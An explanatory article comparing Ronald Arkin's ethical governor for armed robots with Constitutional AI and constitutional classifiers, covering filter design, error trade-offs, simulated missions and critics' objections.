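# Ethical governors for robots compared with Constitutional AI and constitutional classifiers

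## The basic ideas behind rule-based filters for machines

A rule-based filter is a part of a machine that uses rules to decide whether another part's proposal may go ahead. The proposal might be a robot's next movement, a shot from an armed drone or a paragraph of text. The roboticist Ronald Arkin called this kind of filter an *ethical governor* in his design for armed robots. The term now covers any component that checks a machine's proposed action against rules and then passes, blocks or changes it. More recent work on language models starts from rules in ordinary prose. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short list of written principles, called its constitution. Constitutional classifiers, also from Anthropic, are separate models that block harmful text. They learn to do this from examples generated from written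 rules.

Aviation uses the same arrangement to enforce physical safety rather than ethical rules. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a general scheme. A primary controller, such as a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, issues a desired command, u_des. A second component takes that command and the current state of the machine and issues the actual command, u_act. It must first keep the machine within its safety constraints, and then keep u_act as close as possible to u_des, commonly by minimizing the distance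 ‖u_act − u_des‖, so a safe command passes through unchanged.

Engineers can verify the smaller component that enforces the constraints without understanding the primary controller, and the proof still holds if they replace that controller with a far more complicated one. However, the proof is about a model of the machine, so it no longer applies if the real machine differs too much from the model. A useful filter also has to anticipate violations before they become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no command can now prevent it from doing so.

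### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, has two standard ways of obtaining the rules. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, trace them to papers from 1991 and 2000. A top-down design fixes an ethical theory or a set of rules in advance, such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, and has the machine apply it. A bottom-up design starts without a theory, and the machine learns by trying courses of action and receiving rewards for the praiseworthy ones.

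A rejected card payment illustrates the difference between top-down and bottom-up filters. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how Allen drove from Texas to California and had his card rejected when he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast. The company's computer had flagged the purchase because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home and he had not used the card on the way. A top-down filter would contain an explicit rule, such as refusing any purchase more than 500 miles from home unless earlier purchases lie along the route. A bottom-up filter would instead have learned from many past payments, honest and fraudulent, which patterns tend to go with fraud, and distance from home might be one factor among hundreds.

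The one-line rule is a *hand-coded constraint*, a rule that programmers have written as a logical formula over conditions the machine can detect. People can read it, test it before use and correct it, but it covers only what the programmer thought of. Allen and colleagues describe a "bounded morality" that works as long as every situation fits the constraints the designers predicted. They also distinguish specific constraints ("Obey posted speed limits") from abstract ones ("Never cause harm to a human being"), and hard constraints, which nothing overrides, from soft ones, which other goals may stretch. Abstract constraints give programmers the most trouble. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, write that programmers can include a general term only in reduced form, if at all, with one, preferably clear, interpretation.

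Learning reduces the need for foresight, but someone still has to decide what to reward. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, thought it unclear what the goal should be for a machine that evolves its own morality, or how to define that goal usefully.

Many systems, including Constitutional AI, mix the two approaches. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) classifies Constitutional AI as a rule-based method, which is fair in that its norms come from explicit principles. But the model learns from examples and scores that those principles helped to produce, rather than having the principles written into it as code.

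### The robot and the language model

A robot has sensors, such as cameras and laser rangefinders, and actuators, the motors that move it or its tools. Two kinds of software connect the sensors to the actuators. Planning works out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Reactive control links sensor readings directly to simple behaviour, such as stopping when something comes too close. Wallach describes Rodney Brooks's robots, which used reactive control and had no internal picture of their surroundings. Other robots combine planning and reactive control. Charisi and colleagues describe a three-layer design in which a software agent makes discrete decisions and a middle layer turns them into continuous control of the physical machine.

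That design leaves a convenient place for a governor, after the robot has made a decision but before any motor has turned. The governor's rules need facts such as "a person is in the room", but sensors produce numbers, so other software must first turn those numbers into statements. If that software mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, even a perfect rule will give the wrong answer.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. A filter can check the user's request before the model starts or the answer after the model has written it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) calls these input and output guardrails. The paper also shows how little now separates language models from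 robots. When a language model runs as an agent, its text triggers actions, so the words "steer left" can become a steering command.

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text so that it can continue text, then tune it to give good answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the *preference model* (many papers say "reward model"), to score any answer. The preference model scores the language model's answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. In Constitutional AI, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, another AI does the comparing. A preference model and a filter can both score an answer, but in this role the preference model supplies a reward during training and doesn't block anything a user later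 asks for.

The developer chooses what the tuning rewards. A developer who rewards following instructions and adds no training to avoid harm gets a *helpful-only model*, which may answer harmful requests, such as how to make a poison, as readily as harmless ones. Such a model is useful for testing filters, because researchers know that the filter is mostly responsible when harmful answers do not get through.

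### Veto, modification and replanning

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that an alarm prevents nothing on its own, so some component must have the authority to intervene. That component can intervene in three main ways.

In a *veto*, the filter blocks the proposal and puts nothing, or a fixed default, in its place. Auto GCAS did this over Arizona when it overrode the control inputs, rolled the wings level and pulled up. A chatbot's stock refusal is also a veto. In a *modification*, the filter substitutes a permissible version of the proposal, such as the same robot arm movement at a slower speed. In *replanning*, the filter returns the problem to the part that made the proposal, which must produce a new one that goes through the same check. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this for language-model agents, which may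 proceed, correct themselves or refer the matter to a human.

Vetoing an output works fairly well for text, because a missing paragraph rarely injures anyone, though a person who needed it goes without. But vetoing a moving machine's action can kill someone. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at speed, where the refusal itself causes the crash. They criticize existing guardrails for language models for detecting a danger and refusing without specifying what should happen next.

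Modification is harder to apply to text than to robot commands. The distance between two steering angles is a number, so "the nearest safe command" has a definite meaning. Nobody has an equally obvious way to measure the distance between a dangerous paragraph and a harmless one that still answers the question. Replanning also has a drawback, because it takes time, which the student pilot did not have.

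### A check at run time or a rule in training

Governors and Constitutional AI differ mainly in when they apply their rules. A run-time check operates while the machine is in use, and every proposal it covers must go through it. A rule used only in training shapes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and no component looks the rule up when a user later types a question. The model behaves as the rule requires if the training succeeded, but the rule offers no further protection on any kind of question where the training failed.

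An ethical governor is a run-time check, whereas Constitutional AI is a training method, and the critique it uses to improve answers during training does not check answers afterwards. Bandara and colleagues similarly divide the field into three approaches: training, which puts principles into the weights and makes compliance probable but not certain; run-time guardrails, which intercept actions and test them against rules; and audits, which find violations after the event.

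They then argue that the agent should instead consult a set of rules in its own reasoning before every consequential action, and they report that this gives more robust compliance than enforcement from outside. The limitations they list are a reason for caution. The same query can get different decisions on different runs, and a hostile prompt can lead the model to break a rule. In such a design, the part that checks an action has the same weaknesses as the part that proposes it, whereas a separate filter's weaknesses may be different.

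Constitutional classifiers involve both training and run time. Developers use written rules to generate the examples from which the classifier learns, and the trained classifier then checks another model as it runs. The classifier therefore applies a learned approximation of the rules, which may depart from them in ways that nobody wrote down.

Developers can also put a constitution into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares four versions of this approach in medical ethics, including an empty baseline and a constitution drawn from the American Medical Association's principles. The approach doesn't change the model's weights. The same model reads the rules at run time and writes the answer, so no separate component enforces them.

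*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) reviews methods for proving, before deployment, that an agent will follow certain rules. Such a proof is useful but not sufficient for an agent that keeps learning, or for an open system in which unfamiliar agents come and go. Costantini proposes keeping the proof and adding checks while the agent operates.

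### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many filters compute a score and act when it rises above a set value, called the *threshold*. Robot engineers often use the same logic with the scale reversed. For example, the filters in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compute a margin of safety and step in when it falls to a set minimum or below.

Suppose 100 card payments, 10 fraudulent and 90 honest, pass through a filter that gives each a score between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented.

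| Threshold | Frauds blocked | Frauds let through (false negatives) | Honest payments blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

A *false positive* is a harmless case that the filter blocks, like Allen's tank of fuel, and a *false negative* is a harmful case that it lets through. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops three more frauds but turns away ten more honest customers. A better filter could reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. With language models, researchers call the result of false positives *over-refusal*.

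The rarity of harmful cases also matters. If the same ten frauds were among 10,000 payments, and honest payments scored as before, the filter at the lower threshold would still block 12 in every 90 honest payments. It would therefore block 1,332 of the 9,990 honest payments to catch nine frauds. Harmful requests to a public chatbot are probably similarly rare, so even a false-positive rate that sounds small can make a filter unbearable to use.

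A hand-coded constraint is either true or false, but it often depends on a threshold in the software that reads the sensors. For example, somebody had to decide how high the vision system's confidence must be before "a person is in the room" counts as true.

### What plain language gains, and where filters err

How much the newer methods improve on the governor depends first on the advantages of writing rules in plain language instead of code. One advantage is less manual work, and *Principles2Plan* (2025) treats language models as a practical way to reduce the work of encoding ethical rules for planning software. Another may be flexibility. Anthropic's recent constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. However, a plain-language rule that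 leaves room for judgment can also be misread, and engineers cannot prove much about it in advance.

Second, it depends on where the filters err, in which direction and how often. Some error may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that could output any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no. The theorem has limited practical force because real systems cap the length of an answer. The possible answers therefore form a finite list, and any fixed rule over a finite list is decidable in principle. The problem is usually that the policy isn't fully specified. For example, nobody has yet said exactly which texts would violate the policy "give no serious help to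 a poisoner".

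## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

In 2006 Arkin, who directs a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the US Army Research Office to fund work on the ethics of robots that could kill without direct human control. He told Communications of the ACM that it was "a hard sell", and the $300,000 he got over three years was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. He spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing a system, and the third building and testing a prototype. Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan worked on the governor with him, and they described it together in 2009.

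The governor is one part of a larger design. Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, list three others: ethical behaviour control, which shapes what the robot proposes; an ethical adaptor, which changes the robot's limits after something has gone wrong; and a responsibility advisor, which shows the human operators what they are responsible for. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* describes the project's goal as "an artificial conscience".

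The word "governor" refers to James Watt's mechanical device, which kept a steam engine running within set limits. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan thought of the robot's reactive software as an engine that produces behaviour, and they wanted a device to keep it within ethical limits.

### Between the controller and the weapon

The team called the governor largely a "bolt-on" component. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the low-level controllers that move the vehicle and fire its weapons. They made it a bottleneck so that every lethal action would get a second check. It depends little on the planning software, so engineers could add it even to a robot with no planner.

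Its formal task is short. Let ρ be the response that the robot's controller proposes in some situation, and let P_l-ethical be the set of ethical lethal responses. For any lethal ρ, the governor G does this:

- G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ belongs to P_l-ethical
- G(ρ) = ∅, the null response, if it does not

Under this definition, the governor can only veto an unethical attack, whereas the safety filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe look for the permissible command nearest to the desired one. The definition also covers only lethal responses, so none of the rules the governor checks forbid a robot from flying into a house by mistake or failing to protect someone.

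When the governor blocks an attack, it alerts the operator and notifies the planning software, which can replan the manoeuvre or the whole mission. Besides vetoing attacks and replanning, the complete system allows a form of modification through the choice of weapon and aim.

### The constraint record

The governor's rules come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that define when force is allowed on a particular mission. The laws of war are international and change slowly, so the team stored them in what they called long-term memory, where any change needs permission from two people. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory. Both memories are databases of constraints, and each constraint is a record with the same fields. The team's published example is a rule about cultural landmarks.

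| Field | What it holds | The landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule is in use on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short label for people | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | Bars attacks on cultural property, including religious, artistic and scientific buildings |
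| Classification | A class used to sort the rules, such as proportionality | Omitted from the example |
| Logical form | The condition that the machine evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Only the last field determines whether the robot may fire, though the type and the active flag determine how and whether the governor uses that field. The descriptions let an operator find out why the robot didn't fire. A programmer could change or delete them without affecting the robot's behavior. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the plain-language text itself shapes the model's behavior.

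The governor's decisions therefore depend heavily on how the law is translated into a formula. The law in the example protects buildings from attack. The formula blocks an attack on any identified target *near* a landmark, which is a different and in some ways broader rule. Someone had to decide what distance counts as near and which places to mark as landmarks on the map. The full description doesn't settle either question.

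The prototype used propositional logic, a simple form of logic in which whole statements are either true or false and are joined by words such as AND. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said of the logic in this work, "It doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases."

### From evidence to permission

A cycle begins when the controller proposes a response. An *evidence generator* turns the proposal, the sensor data, information about the target and the mission map into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). It posts these statements on a *blackboard*, a shared store that the rest of the governor can read. The governor rebuilds the blackboard for every new proposal, so it never relies on old statements.

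The most important of the statements is that the target has been "sufficiently discriminated". The design relies on the robot's perception to supply each possible target as a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the target isn't sufficiently discriminated and the robot may not attack it, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.

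For a target that passes, a *constraint marshaller* fetches all the active rules. A *constraint interpreter*, which the team wrote in the programming language Lisp, then tests them against the blackboard, starting with the prohibitions. Each prohibition describes a forbidden situation, and if any is true, the governor blocks the attack. If a previously identified target has surrendered or been wounded, the robot then treats it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise, it reports the violation, replans and continues its mission.

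If all the prohibitions are false, the interpreter checks the obligations, such as a requirement to engage enemy convoys. The robot may fire if at least one obligation is true. If none applies, it doesn't fire, even though no rule forbids it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this strict requirement in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that permission alone is not enough to justify killing. Each attack should trace back to an order that a human gave, which also makes it easier to determine who is responsible.

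The two tests strongly bias the design towards holding fire. A missing obligation only makes the robot passive, though a missing prohibition could allow a wrongful attack. Errors in the evidence can wrongly prevent an attack or wrongly permit one. For example, a false entry on the blackboard that "the target is an enemy convoy" can satisfy the obligation without triggering any prohibition.

### The search for a proportionate attack

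An attack that passes both tests still has to be proportionate, which in the laws of war means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain. The part of the governor that handles this is the *collateral damage estimator*. It works through the following search:

1. Pick the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would do so, and discard any that violates a prohibition.
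3. For each remaining position, estimate the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. Keep the position with the least.
4. If that figure is acceptable for a target of this importance, return the weapon and the position. If not, or if no position survived, move to the next most effective weapon and search again.
5. If no weapons are left, report failure, and the governor blocks the attack.

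A table defines what counts as "acceptable" in step 4. People assign each target a level of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the table gives how much collateral damage the robot may cause at that level.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the robot may cause |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The team stressed that these values are purely hypothetical. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, which suggests that the team didn't choose the values with much care. But the design needs a table like this, and the table contains the hardest moral judgment in the system. The software only looks up the answer. The people who fill in the table and assign the necessity level have to weigh civilian harm against military necessity beforehand, without seeing the scene.

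The order of the search also has moral consequences. The search finds the least harmful position for the first weapon that passes, then stops without checking whether a smaller weapon would kill fewer civilians. In the prototype's invented figures, a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance of neutralising a small convoy and can harm noncombatants within 20 feet. A GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, has a 90% chance and a radius of 2,000 feet. Once the search finds an acceptable place to drop the bomb, it stops without evaluating the missile.

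### Two simulated missions

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions, and described two scenarios in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set path over an area with two kill zones. Its targets have a military necessity of 2, which permits no more than low collateral damage. The team set the underlying controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

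In the first mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts to the blackboard that the target is identified, is a muster (a gathering of troops), is within the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. This evidence triggers the landmark prohibition. The governor vetoes the attack outright and reports the responsible constraint to the planning software, and the aircraft resumes its mission.

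The scene was based on a real event, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reached the same decision as the human soldiers, but this is weak evidence that it works, because its designers knew the right answer when they wrote the rule.

In the second mission, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy's position, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the estimator searches for a position from which to release the GBU-12. The governor rejects one position that would damage the hospital, because attacking hospitals is prohibited. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because that much harm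 is unacceptable at this level of necessity. It eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, and the attack goes ahead.

The people in the taxi may die. Every position for the bomb would have left some danger to civilians, but the table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor modified the attack instead of vetoing it. The team wrote that the governor minimises casualties, which is true of the positions it compared for the GBU-12. But the published algorithm did not include the four Hellfires on board in the comparison. A commander might well have preferred the bomb anyway, because a single missile would rarely stop the convoy, but that choice should be made openly rather than determined by the order of a loop.

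Both demonstrations show that rules about hospitals and cemeteries can be written as formulas, and that a program can apply them to a proposed attack quickly enough to be useful and explain which rule it applied. That was worth establishing in 2009. But the simulation supplied the facts, including that the people were enemy fighters, the place was a cemetery and the vehicle was a taxi. The scenarios give no error rate because they leave out the difficult cases, such as a blurred image, an armed farmer, an ambulance carrying ammunition or an enemy who has worked out that the robot won't fire near a mosque. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe the research as "proof of concept only".

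### The responsibility advisor and the override

Before a mission, the *responsibility advisor* shows the operator what the robot will be obliged and forbidden to do. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays the obligations one at a time in plain text, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility. In a feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user, and the advisor displayed the right rules for two missions: the cemetery and one based on footage of an American helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man. It was still unknown whether such advice makes real users obey the law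 more often.

The design also lets people overrule the governor. Anyone at the console can stop an attack that the governor has permitted, immediately and without giving reasons. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off every rule that the attack would break, and the system sends a record to legal counsel. Arkin and colleagues argue that the machine then becomes an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot, and that the soldier takes on all the responsibility.

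They were uneasy about this second power. They allowed for it because the philosopher Michael Walzer held that leaders may override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", but they added that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That claim goes too far, because leaving out the override removes only one way of firing wrongly, and the robot could still kill a civilian it mistook for a fighter.

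The override logic also has a flaw. Final permission to fire is the *exclusive or* of the governor's decision and the override, so the system may fire when exactly one of the two is true. The override therefore reverses the governor's decision, whichever way it went. Suppose the operator uses it to stop a permitted attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital. The governor's decision then changes to "no", and if the override is still on, the formula gives permission to fire. A real system would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed, or require the two signatures at that point.

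### Can the robot tell who is a civilian?

The team believed that machines would eventually be able to tell targets apart accurately and measure their own uncertainty despite the fog of war, and called this a "major assumption" of their research. Much of the criticism of the governor is about whether this assumption was justified.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. He argues that those systems would need three things that robots lack. The first is adequate sensing. Cameras and lasers may establish that something is a human being, but not much else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. The second is a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention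 relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant. The third is the battlefield awareness and everyday reasoning that soldiers use to make up for vague definitions.

The point about definitions is the most damaging to the governor, because better cameras won't solve the problem. The governor must classify a person as a combatant or noncombatant before it can apply any rule. In an insurgency, that classification often depends on what the person has been doing and intends to do, which a single image can't show. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe.

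The governor's 2009 prototype did have an inference engine, the Lisp interpreter, although Sharkey writes that the governor has none. It could infer "A AND B" from "A" and "B". Sharkey's larger complaint still holds, because that kind of inference is much simpler than working out why a crowd has suddenly started running.

Sharkey makes a similar distinction about proportionality. He calls choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage the easy problem, and notes that the US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". If 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the expected military gain justifies the harm to civilians, and so whether to attack at all. The governor's search addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, the governor relies on a table of necessity that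 humans fill in beforehand, but Sharkey thinks a responsible commander must make that judgment in context.

Arkin had set out his side of the argument a couple of years earlier. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, doesn't claim that robots will be perfectly ethical, only that they can do better than human soldiers. He gives six reasons:

- A robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.
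- Its sensors may one day be better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment.
- It needn't suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.
- It can combine more information from more sources before it fires.
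- It could watch the soldiers alongside it and report their violations.

To compare robots with human soldiers, Arkin relies on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging their property or hitting or kicking them when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

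These figures are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about discrimination because they mostly concern cruelty and indifference. A robot that never kicks a villager may still be unable to tell the villager from a gunman. The first reason is the strongest. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so he has a motive to shoot early, whereas a robot can wait. A commander could therefore set the certainty threshold τ much higher for a machine than any human could safely use, accepting that more enemies would escape. This requires no advance in perception, but it does require the certainty λ to be reliable, since a high threshold gives no protection against a system that is confidently wrong.

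Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining" includes algorithms that can discriminate between combatants and noncombatants better than people do, so he and Sharkey agree that the technology didn't exist when they wrote. They disagree about whether to plan on it being developed. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable and wanted a ban instead.

Modern image recognition has changed the problem but has not removed it. Spiegel (2024) makes the general point in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that ethical decisions often depend on how a system classifies objects, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep learning software arrives at a classification. An inspector could read every rule in Arkin's governor in an afternoon, but if a neural network classified someone as a "combatant", the inspector would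 not know why the rule for combatants applied to that person.

### Is a governor the right idea?

Other critics object to the idea itself, even with perfect sensors. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argues that the comparison with a steam engine is misleading because Watt's device involved no clash of interests, whereas the designer or operator of an armed robot has interests that conflict with restraining it. One might say that the owner of a steam engine wants it not to blow up, while an army wants to win and also writes the rules that are supposed to hold it back. Matthias adds that a governor treats morality as a feedback loop that corrects deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent. He also argues that Arkin's design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

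The remark about feedback fits Watt's governor better than Arkin's. The 2009 prototype checks each proposal once and passes, changes or blocks it, but doesn't measure how far behaviour has strayed and correct it. The nearest thing to a feedback loop in the wider design is the ethical adaptor, which keeps a number called V_guilt. The number rises each time the system registers a violation, which it needs human input to do. Once the number passes a set maximum, the system permits no lethal responses, so the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name than guilt. He borrows a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised researchers to give parts of their programs names like "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed the programs understood anything. If the governor were renamed "rule checker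 7", it would still check rules, but few people would describe the robot as ethical.

Matthias gave more detail on conflicts of interest in a German interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe") (Reisener and Lehr, 2012). He said that military officials draw up rules of engagement in secret and that outsiders cannot check whether the robot's code matches them. He would take moral robots seriously only if independent third parties built the moral component and the public could inspect it. Arkin's design includes some outside scrutiny, since a record of each forced attack is supposed to go to international authorities as well as military lawyers. This scrutiny covers cases in which people break the rules but does not address bad rules.

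Matthias also claimed that the rules contradict each other. His example came from rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects. Another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying in enemy airspace under the control of the enemy's aviation authority, which would include airliners. This is a good argument against careless drafting, but the governor puts prohibitions before obligations, and a single prohibition that applies is enough to block an attack. A robot that recognised an airliner would therefore leave it alone. The contradiction would protect some legitimate targets from attack rather than endanger civilians. Writing for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin later accepted that ethical rules are usually abstract and open to interpretation, and that they often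 conflict in ways nobody knows how to resolve.

The objection about dissent is harder to answer. Human soldiers sometimes refuse immoral orders, and Reisener and Lehr cite Matthias's example of soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not fire on their fellow citizens. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan say that a robot, too, should refuse an unethical order. But the governor can refuse only what someone has programmed it to refuse. A regime that wanted its robots to shoot demonstrators would leave out the prohibition or turn off its "active" flag.

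Matthias had earlier described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns and acts in ways nobody could predict, so that it is unfair to blame any human for what it does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that nobody could justly answer for the war crimes of a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues reply that the gap closes if people explicitly accept responsibility and the ethical rules stay readable and don't change during a mission. This works fairly well for the rules but less well for perception, because an operator may have typed their name in good faith without being able to foresee that the robot would mistake a wedding for a gathering of fighters. A signature helps a court establish who agreed to take the blame, but it doesn't by itself make the blame fair.

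After the first exchanges, Fleischman (2015) criticised the governor on both software engineering and ethical grounds in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*. Sparrow's later position, in *Robots and respect*, is more divided. He argues that building "ethical robots" doesn't get rid of the discrimination problem, but that confining them to narrow settings would make it much easier. A robot hunting submarines in the open sea, for instance, would plausibly meet few civilians. He also thinks that Arkin's test, whether the robot does better than people usually do, depends on a contested moral view in which outcomes are what count. Someone who holds that killing a person requires a certain kind of respect for them won't be satisfied by a lower death toll. Yet Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

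Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department after handing in their projects, and he didn't know whether the department would ever use the governor. In UNODA's collection, he estimated that this kind of ethical autonomy was probably still a decade or two away from use on the battlefield. By then, he and his colleagues had used the same basic design in a small humanoid robot that intervenes when relations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers go wrong.

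## Later governors for robots that work among people

Arkin's 2009 governor could treat doing nothing as the cautious choice, because an armed robot that holds fire may let an enemy escape but kills nobody. For a robot that works among people, doing nothing is often unsafe. If the robot stands still when someone is about to fall, the person gets hurt. Later designers therefore built governors that could start an action as well as stop one.

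Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they believed the design would also suit homes and healthcare. They expected healthcare to need deeper reasoning than the battlefield, because the laws of war state fairly clearly what soldiers must and must not do.

### A mediator for patients with Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, and the resulting blank expression makes their feelings hard to read. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) write in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* that even experienced caregivers see patients with this "expressive mask" as more depressed and less mentally able than patients without it. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) designed a governor for a robot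 that monitors a session between a patient and a caregiver and steps in if the session goes wrong.

Most of this governor's parts, including the blackboard and the rule interpreter, come from the 2009 governor. Microphones, a camera and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat supply the data. The rules come from clinical manuals instead of the laws of war, and each record has one new field that names a response. This governor has to choose something to say or do, whereas the older one's only positive output was permission to fire.

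| Rule | Type | What triggers it | One possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays too loud for too long | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient's foul words pass a set number | As for yelling |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | As for yelling |
| Withdrawal | Prohibition | The patient stays silent for too long | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
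| Staying | Obligation | The patient's seat is empty for too long | A request to come back and continue |
| Safety | Obligation | The situation matches a listed risk to either person | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

The robot uses three numbers to detect yelling. During the first few minutes, it measures the average volume of the patient's voice, α. It then detects yelling if the voice stays above α + τ_voiceDB for longer than τ_yellingTime. Shim and Arkin left both thresholds to be determined by experiment. Measuring each patient's own voice makes sense because some people are naturally loud, but a patient who arrives angry will set the baseline too high, and the robot may then miss the yelling.

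If several rules apply at once, the robot follows a priority order set by an expert, with safety at the top. It speaks one line, from the highest-ranked rule, and may add gestures from lower-ranked rules if they don't need the same motors. It also keeps a short history so it can drop an intervention that has already failed.

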